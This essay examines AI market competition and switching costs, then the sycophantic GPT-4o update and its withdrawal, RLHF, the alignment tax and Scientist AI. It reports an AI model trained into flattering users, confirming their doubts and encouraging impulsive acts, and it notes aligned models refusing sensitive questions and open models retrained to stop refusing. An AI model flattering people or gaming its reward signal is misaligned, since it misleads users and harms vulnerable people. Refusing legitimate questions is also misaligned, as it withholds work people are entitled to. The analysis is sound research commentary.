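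Alibaba released new models often, and some of them met needs that other companies had neglected. Hardly anyone on OpenRouter used medium-sized open models (15 billion to 70 billion parameters) until Alibaba released Qwen2.5 Coder 32B in November 2024. Programming made up 40 to 60 percent of Qwen's use. Aubakirova and colleagues also found that open model families tended to lose share when their makers stopped improving them.

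Llama's early popularity created some switching costs. A developer who had adapted Llama to legal writing would have to repeat the training on Qwen, then test the result. But the developer could reuse the same training examples, and this further training costs far less than building the original model. Developers starting a new project had nothing to redo, so Qwen could become the more popular base without anyone converting an existing Llama model.

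A safer open model could spread through new projects in the same way if it were at least as useful as Qwen and its maker kept improving it. But even if it became popular, it might not stay safe, because a developer who can train an open model to write better legal documents can also train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

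## Workplace agents and the cost of leaving a supplier

A developer can replace the model behind a program by editing one line, but a company whose staff work with AI agents depends on more than the model. The agents may hold two years of notes on the company's customers, have access to its files, and follow instructions that employees have refined by trial and error. If a competitor offered an equally good model, the company would still have to replace all of this to switch.

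In *Up the Stack*, an August 2026 essay, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Akash Kapur of the think tank New America argue that AI companies will build up such dependence on purpose, because selling access to models will become a poor business.

### Why selling model access may not pay

Suppose two suppliers offer identical models, and each spends $2 to process a million tokens and charges $5. One cuts its price to $4.90 and wins every customer, so the other cuts to $4.80, and they continue until both charge $2. At that price, neither recovers any of its training costs. Economists call this result the Bertrand paradox.

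Narayanan and Kapur think the market for model access fits the paradox's assumptions unusually well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make models that perform similarly, and customers can see this from hundreds of benchmarks. The three spend similar amounts on training, and each can serve the whole market, whereas railroads often had local monopolies. Cheaper models that are nearly as good would undercut any agreement to keep prices high.

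Narayanan and Kapur cite projections that companies will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover that over five years at a 5 percent profit margin, the companies would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion in revenue a year. The higher figure is about a quarter of today's world GDP.

One analysis compares AI with six earlier industries that needed heavy investment. Railroads, electricity, telecoms and airlines created great value for other businesses, but the companies that built them ended up with thin profits. Telecom capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years during the late 1990s, and the crash that followed erased about $2 trillion in market value. The exceptions were chipmaking, where Taiwan's TSMC won a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips, and cloud computing, where companies kept customers with proprietary services, spending commitments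 and fees for moving data out. Business software companies, whose customers also find it hard to leave, have had gross margins of 75 percent or more for decades.

Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge another possible explanation for this history. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar mainly blames regulation for the thin profits of railroads, electricity and telecoms. If that is right, lightly regulated AI companies might stay profitable without locking customers in. The Bertrand model also covers only a single round of pricing and leaves out switching costs.

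Prices are still far above cost. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers. Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage of computing power that supports such prices to end. Prices may already be under pressure. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell 21 percent in a month, though some of the drop could come from customers choosing cheaper models.

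The argument also depends on no supplier pulling far ahead, because a company with a far better model would not need stored data or contracts to keep its customers. Narayanan and Kapur consider it highly implausible that self-improving AI will give one company a decisive lead. Anthropic seems to disagree. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock-market prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

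### What could hold a customer in place

Suppliers already sell products built on their models, such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. They are also starting to sell agents that work like members of staff. Narayanan and Kapur's example is Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. An agent that works with every team picks up knowledge that nobody has written down. Narayanan and Kapur warn that the agent becomes an employee the company cannot fire unless the supplier makes this knowledge portable.

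*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) describes the imbalance that stored history creates between a supplier and a customer. The supplier can search the whole record of the relationship, while the customer remembers only parts of it, and the gap widens as the record grows. The paper is theoretical and mostly about consumers, but a company would be in the same position if its only record of why it treats one client differently were in an agent's memory. For now, most business data is in older systems such as Salesforce and SAP, which AI companies largely cannot reach.

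Suppliers have had less success with ecosystems, where outside developers build on a product and make it more valuable, as they did with Windows. OpenAI's store for custom chatbots failed to catch on, and Narayanan and Kapur consider Claude's plugins too thin to keep customers from leaving. An agent could also improve by learning from its customers' data, but companies have been reluctant to allow this.

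Contracts do not lock in much business yet either. Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, so the company offers them discounts for multi-year commitments. Kahn reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue still to come, which is roughly eight weeks of sales at its third-quarter total of $16.8 billion. Narayanan and Kapur expect big buyers to insist on portability before they sign. They think bundling is more powerful, because a company that already gets an assistant with its office software would have to pay extra for a rival.

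Employees' habits may tie a company to a supplier for longer than any contract does. Employees learn how to get good work out of one agent and may forget how to do the work without it. Buyers also have trouble judging the quality of work such as a strategy memo, even after they have used it, so they rely on the supplier's reputation. This reliance would be a particular handicap for a safer agent, because nobody sees the accidents it prevents.

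### The cost of moving, in one example

A hypothetical insurance broker with 200 employees has used one supplier's agents for two years to answer customers and draft claims letters. A rival now offers equally capable agents that make fewer dangerous mistakes. The hours in this table are invented for illustration.

| What the broker has to move | How portable it is today | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
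| Documents | Originals are in the broker's own systems, but the new agents have to index them | 40 |
| Connections to other software | Mostly reusable if they follow a common standard | 60 |
| Custom instructions | Plain text, but a different model may need different wording | 80 |
| Permissions | The broker has to set and check them again | 120 |
| Tests of the agents' work | Reusable if the broker wrote and kept them | 200 |
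| The agents' memory | Partly exportable as text, which someone has to check and complete | 300 |
| Staff skill | Not portable, at 6 hours of retraining each | 1,200 |

At $60 an hour, these 2,000 hours cost $120,000. Suppose the current agents' mistakes, such as sending one customer's medical file to another, cost the broker $50,000 a year and its customers another $150,000. The rival's agents would halve both amounts. The broker would save $25,000 a year and take almost five years to recover the cost of moving. If its customers' savings counted too, the move would pay for itself in a little over a year.

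Better export tools would have a limited effect. Even if the broker could transfer the agents' memory and its tests for free, it would need more than three and a half years to recover the cost of switching. If its staff already knew the rival's agents, it would need just under two. A rule that made the broker compensate its customers would help most, because the broker would then count the whole $100,000 a year in its decision.

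The broker could also move gradually, giving the rival's agents new kinds of work first and using coding agents to rebuild the connections to its software.

### What business payments show

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, publishes the best data on business purchasing. It counts how many of its US customers pay each AI supplier each month. The figures below are from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) for January, *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026) for April, *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* for May, and *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) for June, and from Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, for October.

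| Month in 2026 | Pay Anthropic | Pay OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| May (new method) | 41.0% | 39.5% |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Much of the jump in May comes from Ramp's change of method. Ramp reported that Anthropic had gained 2.5 percentage points that month and OpenAI had lost 0.1, so the new method would put Anthropic at 38.5 percent and OpenAI at 39.6 percent in April. On that basis, Anthropic took the lead in May, a month later than Ramp first announced.

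Anthropic rose from about one business in 25 in January 2025 to first place in under a year and a half, so OpenAI's head start did little to keep a rival out. But most businesses seem to have added Anthropic without dropping OpenAI. In January 2026, Ramp found that 16 percent of businesses paid both, which was about four in five of Anthropic's customers. In October, 56.8 percent of businesses paid for any AI product, so given each company's share that month, at least 28.6 percent must have paid both. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) reports that by February Anthropic was also winning about 70 percent of first-time buyers who chose between the two.

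Ramp's customer base is skewed toward technology companies, and many large enterprises pay through other providers, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*. Ramp put paid adoption at 50.6 percent in April. By contrast, a representative Census Bureau survey found that 19.8 percent of US businesses had used AI in the two weeks to May 3, according to Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*. Ramp's data also omits free tools, and a payment does not prove that anyone uses the product.

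Customer counts also don't show how much each customer spends, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) notes. In Ramp's sample, 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. The median business spends $16.32 per employee a month, roughly the price of a basic subscription, and probably has little to move to another supplier. The top 1 percent spend about $10,200. Ramp reports that these businesses use several suppliers and concludes that there is "no vendor lock-in". That conclusion is too strong, because a company can easily add a second supplier for new work and still be unable to remove the first.

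Analysts disagree about how easily these large customers could switch suppliers. Ramp called the cost of switching between Anthropic's models and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, minimal. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that Claude Code is embedded so deeply in customers' software testing and compliance systems that a better model will not displace it. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes describes such deep integration as something Anthropic still has to achieve.

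Сизов reports that in the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic among Ramp's customers as developers took to its GPT-5.6 Sol model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was expensive, and Anthropic had to keep its users' data for 30 days. Mowshowitz also links Anthropic's slower growth to rivals' models and Fable's data terms. Even so, Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent in three months. New spending evidently follows the better model quickly, but these figures don't show whether companies also switch suppliers for work that agents already do.

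Individuals leave AI suppliers more readily than businesses do. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, used card records from 174 million US consumers and found that the major AI services keep only 20 to 45 percent of their paying customers for a year. Switching rises around major model releases. Some people who cancel presumably keep using the free version, so the share who leave altogether may be smaller than these figures suggest.

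The staff-like agents that Narayanan and Kapur worry about most do not yet show up in spending data. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) finds that business use of AI drops sharply at weekends, as other business spending does, and concludes that people still direct most AI use. The pattern is only suggestive, because an agent that answers customers' emails would also be busier on weekdays. Customer service teams' share of AI spending rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October, so more companies may soon have such agents to replace.

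### Microsoft's Copilot

Microsoft could sell its Copilot assistant to companies that already paid for Microsoft 365, an advantage in distribution that Anthropic and OpenAI lacked. Microsoft 365 has 470 million paid seats, according to Redmond's *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (2026). Copilot went on sale to large companies in November 2023. MediaPost's *Microsoft Cloud Services Surpass $100B* (2026) reports that it had at least 20 million paid users by mid-2026, which is a little over 4 percent of those seats. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports more than 7 million workplace seats for ChatGPT, which did not come with office software. Distribution helped Microsoft, but after almost three years most of its customers had apparently not bought Copilot.

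Growth has since picked up. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Copilot's daily users rose nearly 50 percent in the quarter to September 2026 and more than fivefold in a year, though Microsoft gave no new totals. Microsoft has also introduced the E7 license, which combines Copilot with security software and tools for managing agents, and has sold millions of E7 seats. The timing makes it hard to tell how much of the growth comes from a better product. A company that buys E7 will probably find Copilot harder to drop, because the same license covers its security software.

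Microsoft's early lead in AI coding tools did not last. Okta (2026), which manages employee logins, calls Microsoft's GitHub Copilot the first mainstream success of generative AI at work and dates its early lead to June 2022. Copilot began as an autocomplete tool that suggested the next lines of code. Claude Code overtook it once agents could do whole programming tasks, and PitchBook now credits Claude Code with 54 percent of enterprise coding. GitHub's lead in autocomplete evidently gave it limited protection when customers began to want agents.

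### Standards, export tools and rules

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives agents a common way to connect to other software. For example, a company can put a small program, called a server, in front of its customer database. The server lists what an agent can do there, such as look up an order, and any agent that supports MCP can use the server. Without a standard, connecting 5 agents to 40 business systems could take 200 separate connectors. With MCP, developers add support once to each agent and each system, or 45 times in all.

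OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted MCP in 2025. That December, Anthropic gave the protocol to a new foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the nonprofit Linux Foundation. This makes it harder for one supplier to change MCP to favor its own agents. Narayanan and Kapur accept that open standards could keep the connecting layer easy to replace, which would leave more of the value with customers. But MCP does not transfer an agent's memory or retrain staff, and it also makes the current supplier's agents easier to connect to more systems. Apparently nobody has measured whether companies that use MCP change suppliers more often.

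Memory export is at an earlier stage. Anthropic gives new users a prompt to paste into their old assistant, which lists what it has stored about them, and they copy the list into Claude. This works for one person's preferences but would miss much of what an agent had learned from 200 colleagues. No one has measured its effect on switching either.

The European Union's Data Act has given cloud customers the right to switch suppliers since September 2025. They can leave with notice of at most two months, and the old supplier normally has 30 days to complete the move. From January 12, 2027, it may not charge for switching. The supplier must hand over data that the customer's use generated, which probably includes an agent's notes, but it can withhold trade secrets. The act also permits penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, so a multi-year commitment could still keep a customer in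 place. It is too soon to measure the act's effect because switching charges are still legal.

Competition authorities have so far paid little attention to this problem. Narayanan and Kapur write that the US Federal Trade Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority have concentrated on the lower layers of the industry, such as chips and models. In February 2026 the European Commission objected to Meta's exclusion of rival AI assistants from WhatsApp, but that case is about how suppliers reach customers. Narayanan and Kapur want rules on portability and common standards soon, because such measures will be harder to introduce once companies depend on their agents.

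Routing software, which picks a model for each request, has the clearest record of use. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*, reports that 90 percent of Copilot queries now go through an automatic routing mode. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, presents it as protection against dependence on one model and describes models as merely "an input". That view suits Microsoft, since its customers then depend on Copilot instead. Ramp found that in June 2026, 5.8 percent of businesses that pay for AI used platforms offering many models, up from 4.5 percent in January. Of the businesses using these platforms, 96.4 percent also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, so routing has not yet led many of them to leave those suppliers.

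A router could still bring a safer model into offices quickly, much as Apple could bring one to iPhones by changing the model behind Siri. But Copilot's router selects models for the best combination of quality, speed and cost. A safer model that was slightly slower or more expensive would be used less unless Microsoft, a large customer or a regulator made safety one of the criteria.

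## The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model since 2024, with GPT-5, which it presented as safer and less likely to flatter users. The change affected hundreds of millions of people at once. Some users protested so strongly that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, and it did not finally remove the model from ChatGPT until February 2026. This is the clearest AI example of how users may resist a replacement that its maker considers safer.

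### How user approval led to flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, with answers that flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27. On April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

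OpenAI traces the problem to training. During one stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

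Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for 20 percent of the total, the frank answer scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6. If approval counts for 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. Training then pushes the model toward flattery, although nobody at the company wanted that.

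User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and some of its expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the small group of users who tried it liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision and added sycophancy tests to its release process. The update combined several changes, so it is unclear from OpenAI's account how much the thumbs-up data contributed to the sycophancy.

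### Replacement, protest and removal

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT with no transition period. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) records that old conversations opened in GPT-5. The next day, chief executive Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By August 12 all paying users could choose it again, but free users did not get it back. By then Altman had also promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal.

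Some complaints about GPT-5 were unrelated to flattery. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that developers complained of worse performance. Many people blamed the new router, which sent each request to one of several versions of GPT-5 and had faults at launch. OpenAI fixed the router and made GPT-5's tone warmer, with more phrases such as "good question". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, OpenAI found no increase in flattery in its tests.

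On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models offered a warmer style and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business and education customers could use it in custom chatbots until April 3.

That 0.1 percent understates GPT-4o's appeal, because only paying customers could choose it. If 5 percent of users paid, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the choice. OpenAI did not say which users it counted. If it meant the 800 million weekly users it had reported in October, about 800,000 people were still choosing GPT-4o each day.

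### Whether the replacement was safer

OpenAI published several comparisons with GPT-4o. The flattery figures below come from its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The others come from its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), for which psychiatrists and psychologists judged answers in difficult conversations.

| What OpenAI measured | Version of GPT-5 | Change from GPT-4o |
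|---|---|---|
| Flattery score on test prompts | August 2025 | 64% lower (0.145 to 0.052) |
| Flattery in live conversations | August 2025 | 69% lower for free users, 75% for paying users |
| Undesired answers about psychosis, mania and similar problems | October 2025 | 39% lower |
| Undesired answers about self-harm and suicide | October 2025 | 52% lower |
| Undesired answers to emotionally reliant users | October 2025 | 42% lower |

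OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5, so the model's good result on test prompts is unsurprising. The drop in sycophancy in live conversations is more convincing, though OpenAI also measured this itself and called the result preliminary. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 71 to 77 percent of their judgments.

The GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in August was also less safe than the October version of GPT-5. On deliberately difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI's automated test rated the mid-August version's answers as 27 percent compliant with its guidelines, compared with 92 percent for the October version. OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25 percent fewer poor answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, so the August replacement was probably an improvement, but much smaller than the one OpenAI later achieved. GPT-5's main model did worse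 than GPT-4o on some other tests, including one for threatening hate speech.

For *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a study done outside OpenAI, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran 14 scripted conversations five times each on GPT-4o and on GPT-5-mini, a smaller successor, and had an AI model score the answers out of 10. GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o on recognizing crises (9.20 against 8.41) but lower on the safety of its advice (9.28 against 9.70). The gap in crisis recognition was largest in a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, where GPT-4o scored 3.6 early on and GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8.

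Empathy scores were almost the same, at 8.73 and 8.83, and Keeman and Keeman conclude that users had mistaken a change in safety for a loss of empathy. This conclusion is too strong because both scores are near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. A clinical scoring guide also may not measure the humor or familiar style that people missed, and GPT-5-mini was not the main replacement for GPT-4o.

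OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that several wrongful death suits against the company mention GPT-4o. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites Senate testimony from the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They say the chatbot had presented itself as the one who knew him best. The claim that the model's behavior caused or contributed to any of these deaths remains an allegation.

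### The users' case for keeping it

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #Keep4o over nine days in August 2025. About 27 percent expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, 13 percent described relying on it for work, and some did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are better evidence of why people objected than of how many did. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected similar comments in Japanese.

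People who used GPT-4o for work had learned its quirks and built routines around it. One creative professional called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Others found GPT-5 less creative, and its higher coding scores didn't help people who were writing novels. Some users had found comfort in GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post, which received 10,000 upvotes, from a user who said the model had helped them through anxiety and depression.

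Many also objected to the way OpenAI made the change. Paying customers argued that they should be able to choose their model. In February 2026 the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking its promises, including the one about notice. That complaint is hard to dismiss, since OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice but later gave 30 days' notice that it was retiring GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3.

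Replacing a model overnight can harm someone who depends on it, even if the new model is safer on average. A longer transition would have addressed some of the users' objections without keeping GPT-4o available indefinitely.

### Attachment as a switching cost

ChatGPT users faced almost none of the usual switching costs when they moved to GPT-5. They kept the same app, account and old conversations. Those who had built work routines around GPT-4o had to adjust them, but for many others the main loss was the model's manner. Emotional attachment can therefore be a switching cost, and better export tools would not remove it.

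Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested whether receiving emotional support from an AI changes later choices. In two experiments, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude Opus 4.6, participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Among the 944 people in the final analysis, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to an AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person.

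Most of that gap came from people who had talked to a human. About 68 percent of the AI group had wanted an AI before the conversation, so their preference barely changed. In the human group, the share who wanted an AI fell from 62 percent to 45.5 percent. In this case, a short conversation with a stranger drew people away from AI more than a short conversation with an AI attracted them.

A longer experiment, run with OpenAI, found a clearer shift toward AI. Shi and colleagues had 981 people talk to GPT-4o in ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, a human or both.

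| Assigned topics | Would choose an AI: before | After | Would choose a human: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The groups differed at the start despite random assignment, but the effect on AI preference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The contrast with non-personal topics suggests that personal conversation caused the shift, rather than mere familiarity with ChatGPT. This is good evidence of state dependence in what people say they would choose, but the researchers did not track whom participants actually turned to for support.

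The link between agreeableness and attachment is less certain. People whose conversations contained more validation of their feelings were more likely to prefer an AI afterward, but people already drawn to ChatGPT may have shared more feelings for it to validate. The researchers did not vary how agreeable the model was, so they could not rule this out. They also compared AI with humans, so their results do not show that people become attached to a particular model. Someone could come to prefer AI support and still accept GPT-5 in place of GPT-4o.

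### How much protection attachment gave GPT-4o

The episode could mean that selection favored flattery, a less safe trait, and that users' attachment then locked it in. The April update is strong evidence for selection, because users who tried the more flattering model liked it and OpenAI released it for that reason. Even after OpenAI withdrew that update, GPT-4o flattered people more than GPT-5 did. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) that reducing sycophancy can sometimes make users less satisfied.

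The evidence for lock-in is weaker. The protest kept GPT-4o available to paying customers for about six more months and influenced the tone of later models. But OpenAI still moved most users to GPT-5 immediately, ChatGPT kept growing, and a petition with more than 21,000 signatures did not prevent GPT-4o's final removal. The outcome fits better with a small, committed group objecting to a change that the provider could make anyway.

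That does not mean most people preferred GPT-5, because free users could not choose GPT-4o and paying users had to select it from a menu. OpenAI would have learned more about preferences by randomly assigning some free users to each model as the default and letting them switch. Because OpenAI controlled the service, it could decide whether GPT-4o stayed available, whatever users preferred.

OpenAI probably had motives besides safety for retiring GPT-4o. In its January notice, the company cited low use and better successors, and said that retiring the model would let it concentrate on the ones most people used, so a popular model with the same faults might have lasted longer.

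### Hosted models and downloaded weights

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o because the model ran on computers the company controlled and its weights had not been released. The developer of an open-weight model can stop distributing it, but anyone who already has a copy can keep running it or share it. If GPT-4o had been open, its most attached users could have kept using it as long as one company was willing to host it. A government could order hosting companies to drop an unsafe open model, which would cut off many people who lack suitable computers of their own, but private copies would remain.

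The builders of a safer model could therefore replace an unsafe open one only by persuading its users or hosts to switch, and users' attachment would be a much bigger obstacle than it was for OpenAI.

Central control can also work against safety. OpenAI released the flattering April update to ChatGPT users without announcing it, and later removed the update through the same system. A company could use such a system to replace a cautious model with a more pleasing one, and users who preferred the cautious model would have no copy to go back to. Developers can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, but *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) notes that the newest fixed version there dates from November 2024. Even developers therefore cannot get a fixed copy of the later model that ChatGPT users wanted to keep.

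A developer that releases a model's weights gives up the ability to undo an update for every user. OpenAI recognized the flattery in its April update to GPT-4o two days after finishing the release, and could still roll the update back for everyone. The developer of an open model would have had to find the problem before release.

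## Safety methods that AI companies adopted and those they did not

The training method that led to GPT-4o's flattery began as safety research. AI companies adopted it so widely that it is the clearest example of a safety method succeeding in the market. Other safety proposals would replace today's models with different kinds of systems and have no commercial users yet.

### Training on human feedback

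A programmer can easily write a rule that scores a game of chess, but not one that scores how helpful an answer is. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues, including safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, used people's judgments instead. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and the robot was trained to do what the network predicted the person would prefer. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour.

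With a language model, people compare two answers to the same prompt. The scoring network gives the answers scores r(A) and r(B), and training adjusts the scores until this formula fits people's choices as well as possible:

P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. If one scores 2 points higher, its chance is 88 percent. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

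Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied this method to GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest version, the extra training took less than 2 percent of the computing power needed to train GPT-3. A company could therefore improve its existing model on the same chips, with little extra computing power, in a way customers noticed. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT later that year.

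Raters rewarded InstructGPT for following instructions, which protects other people only if the instructions are harmless. It produced fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when users asked it to be respectful, but more when they asked it to be toxic. Companies have since trained their models to refuse many dangerous requests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, describes evidence from some models that such training changes refusals more easily than it changes the models' underlying knowledge. This would help explain why developers can train an open model to stop refusing, although, according to the survey, it does not mean that safety is only a filter on top of the model.

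Raters can also reward only what they recognize as good. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) points out that people reward statements they believe to be true, so a model that knows more than its raters may learn to tell them what they expect to hear. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) objects to the method itself, arguing that rewarding answers for their effect on a person teaches a model to influence people rather than simply inform them.

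### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the performance or money that a developer gives up to make a model safer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with first studying it, in 2021. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax on reasoning as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score doesn't drop.

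*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) measured the tax on two small models by comparing their scores with the alignment setting at 0 and 2. The training rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, before and after | Qwen2.5 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.8 → 60.0 | 71.4 → 69.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 57.0 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 65.5 |
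| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 54.3 → 61.1 | 56.4 → 61.1 |

The paper calls the loss of reasoning ability slight. That is fair for Llama, but Qwen lost a fifth of its mathematics score. Both models became more truthful, so whether the change was worthwhile depends on what a customer uses the model for.

The tax can also take the form of refusals. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 models on cultural knowledge and found that aligned models often refused sensitive questions. The average score on answered questions rose from 0.48 before alignment training to 0.66 after its last stage. Refusals may account for some of that rise, because a model that refuses the hardest questions will score better on the rest. Among the 17 aligned models of known size, the tax was not reliably smaller for larger models. The study attributes the differences mainly to training methods, which developers can change.

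*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the loss of usefulness from making a model safer as inevitable. *EvalSafetyGap* advises researchers to measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume a loss. That advice fits these uneven results better. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text to a model's ordinary training data had only a marginal effect on general ability. It also argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety method if it barely reduces performance and is easy to add to their existing process.

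Human feedback training passed both tests, although it at first made InstructGPT worse at translation and reading comprehension. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary text back into the training. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers anyway. Lower benchmark scores matter commercially only if customers care about what the benchmarks measure.

### Scientist AI

Some researchers doubt that further training can make today's kind of model safe enough. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build an alternative called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the original proposal, argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the means to act. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and very limited means to act.

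The core of LawZero's Scientist AI is the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", which gets 0.05. The training data separates facts from claims. It includes a verified temperature reading as a fact, but it includes a blog post about the climate only as a record that a certain person wrote those words on a certain date. The Predictor must infer whether the post's claim is true. LawZero expects this approach to keep the Predictor from imitating the goals and deceptions in human writing.

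Training also never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it answers. LawZero illustrates the danger of such rewards with the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict the result of Brazil's match. The player can guarantee a correct prediction by forecasting a defeat and then losing on purpose. The Predictor learns only from a fixed set of past data, so it would gain nothing in training by steering events toward its forecasts.

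A separate program decides whether to release each answer. Suppose a user asks whether a procedure would produce 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55 percent. The program then uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of serious harm if the user sees that number and if the user does not. If seeing the number would raise the risk too much, the program withholds the prediction.

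Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm even with this check in place:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

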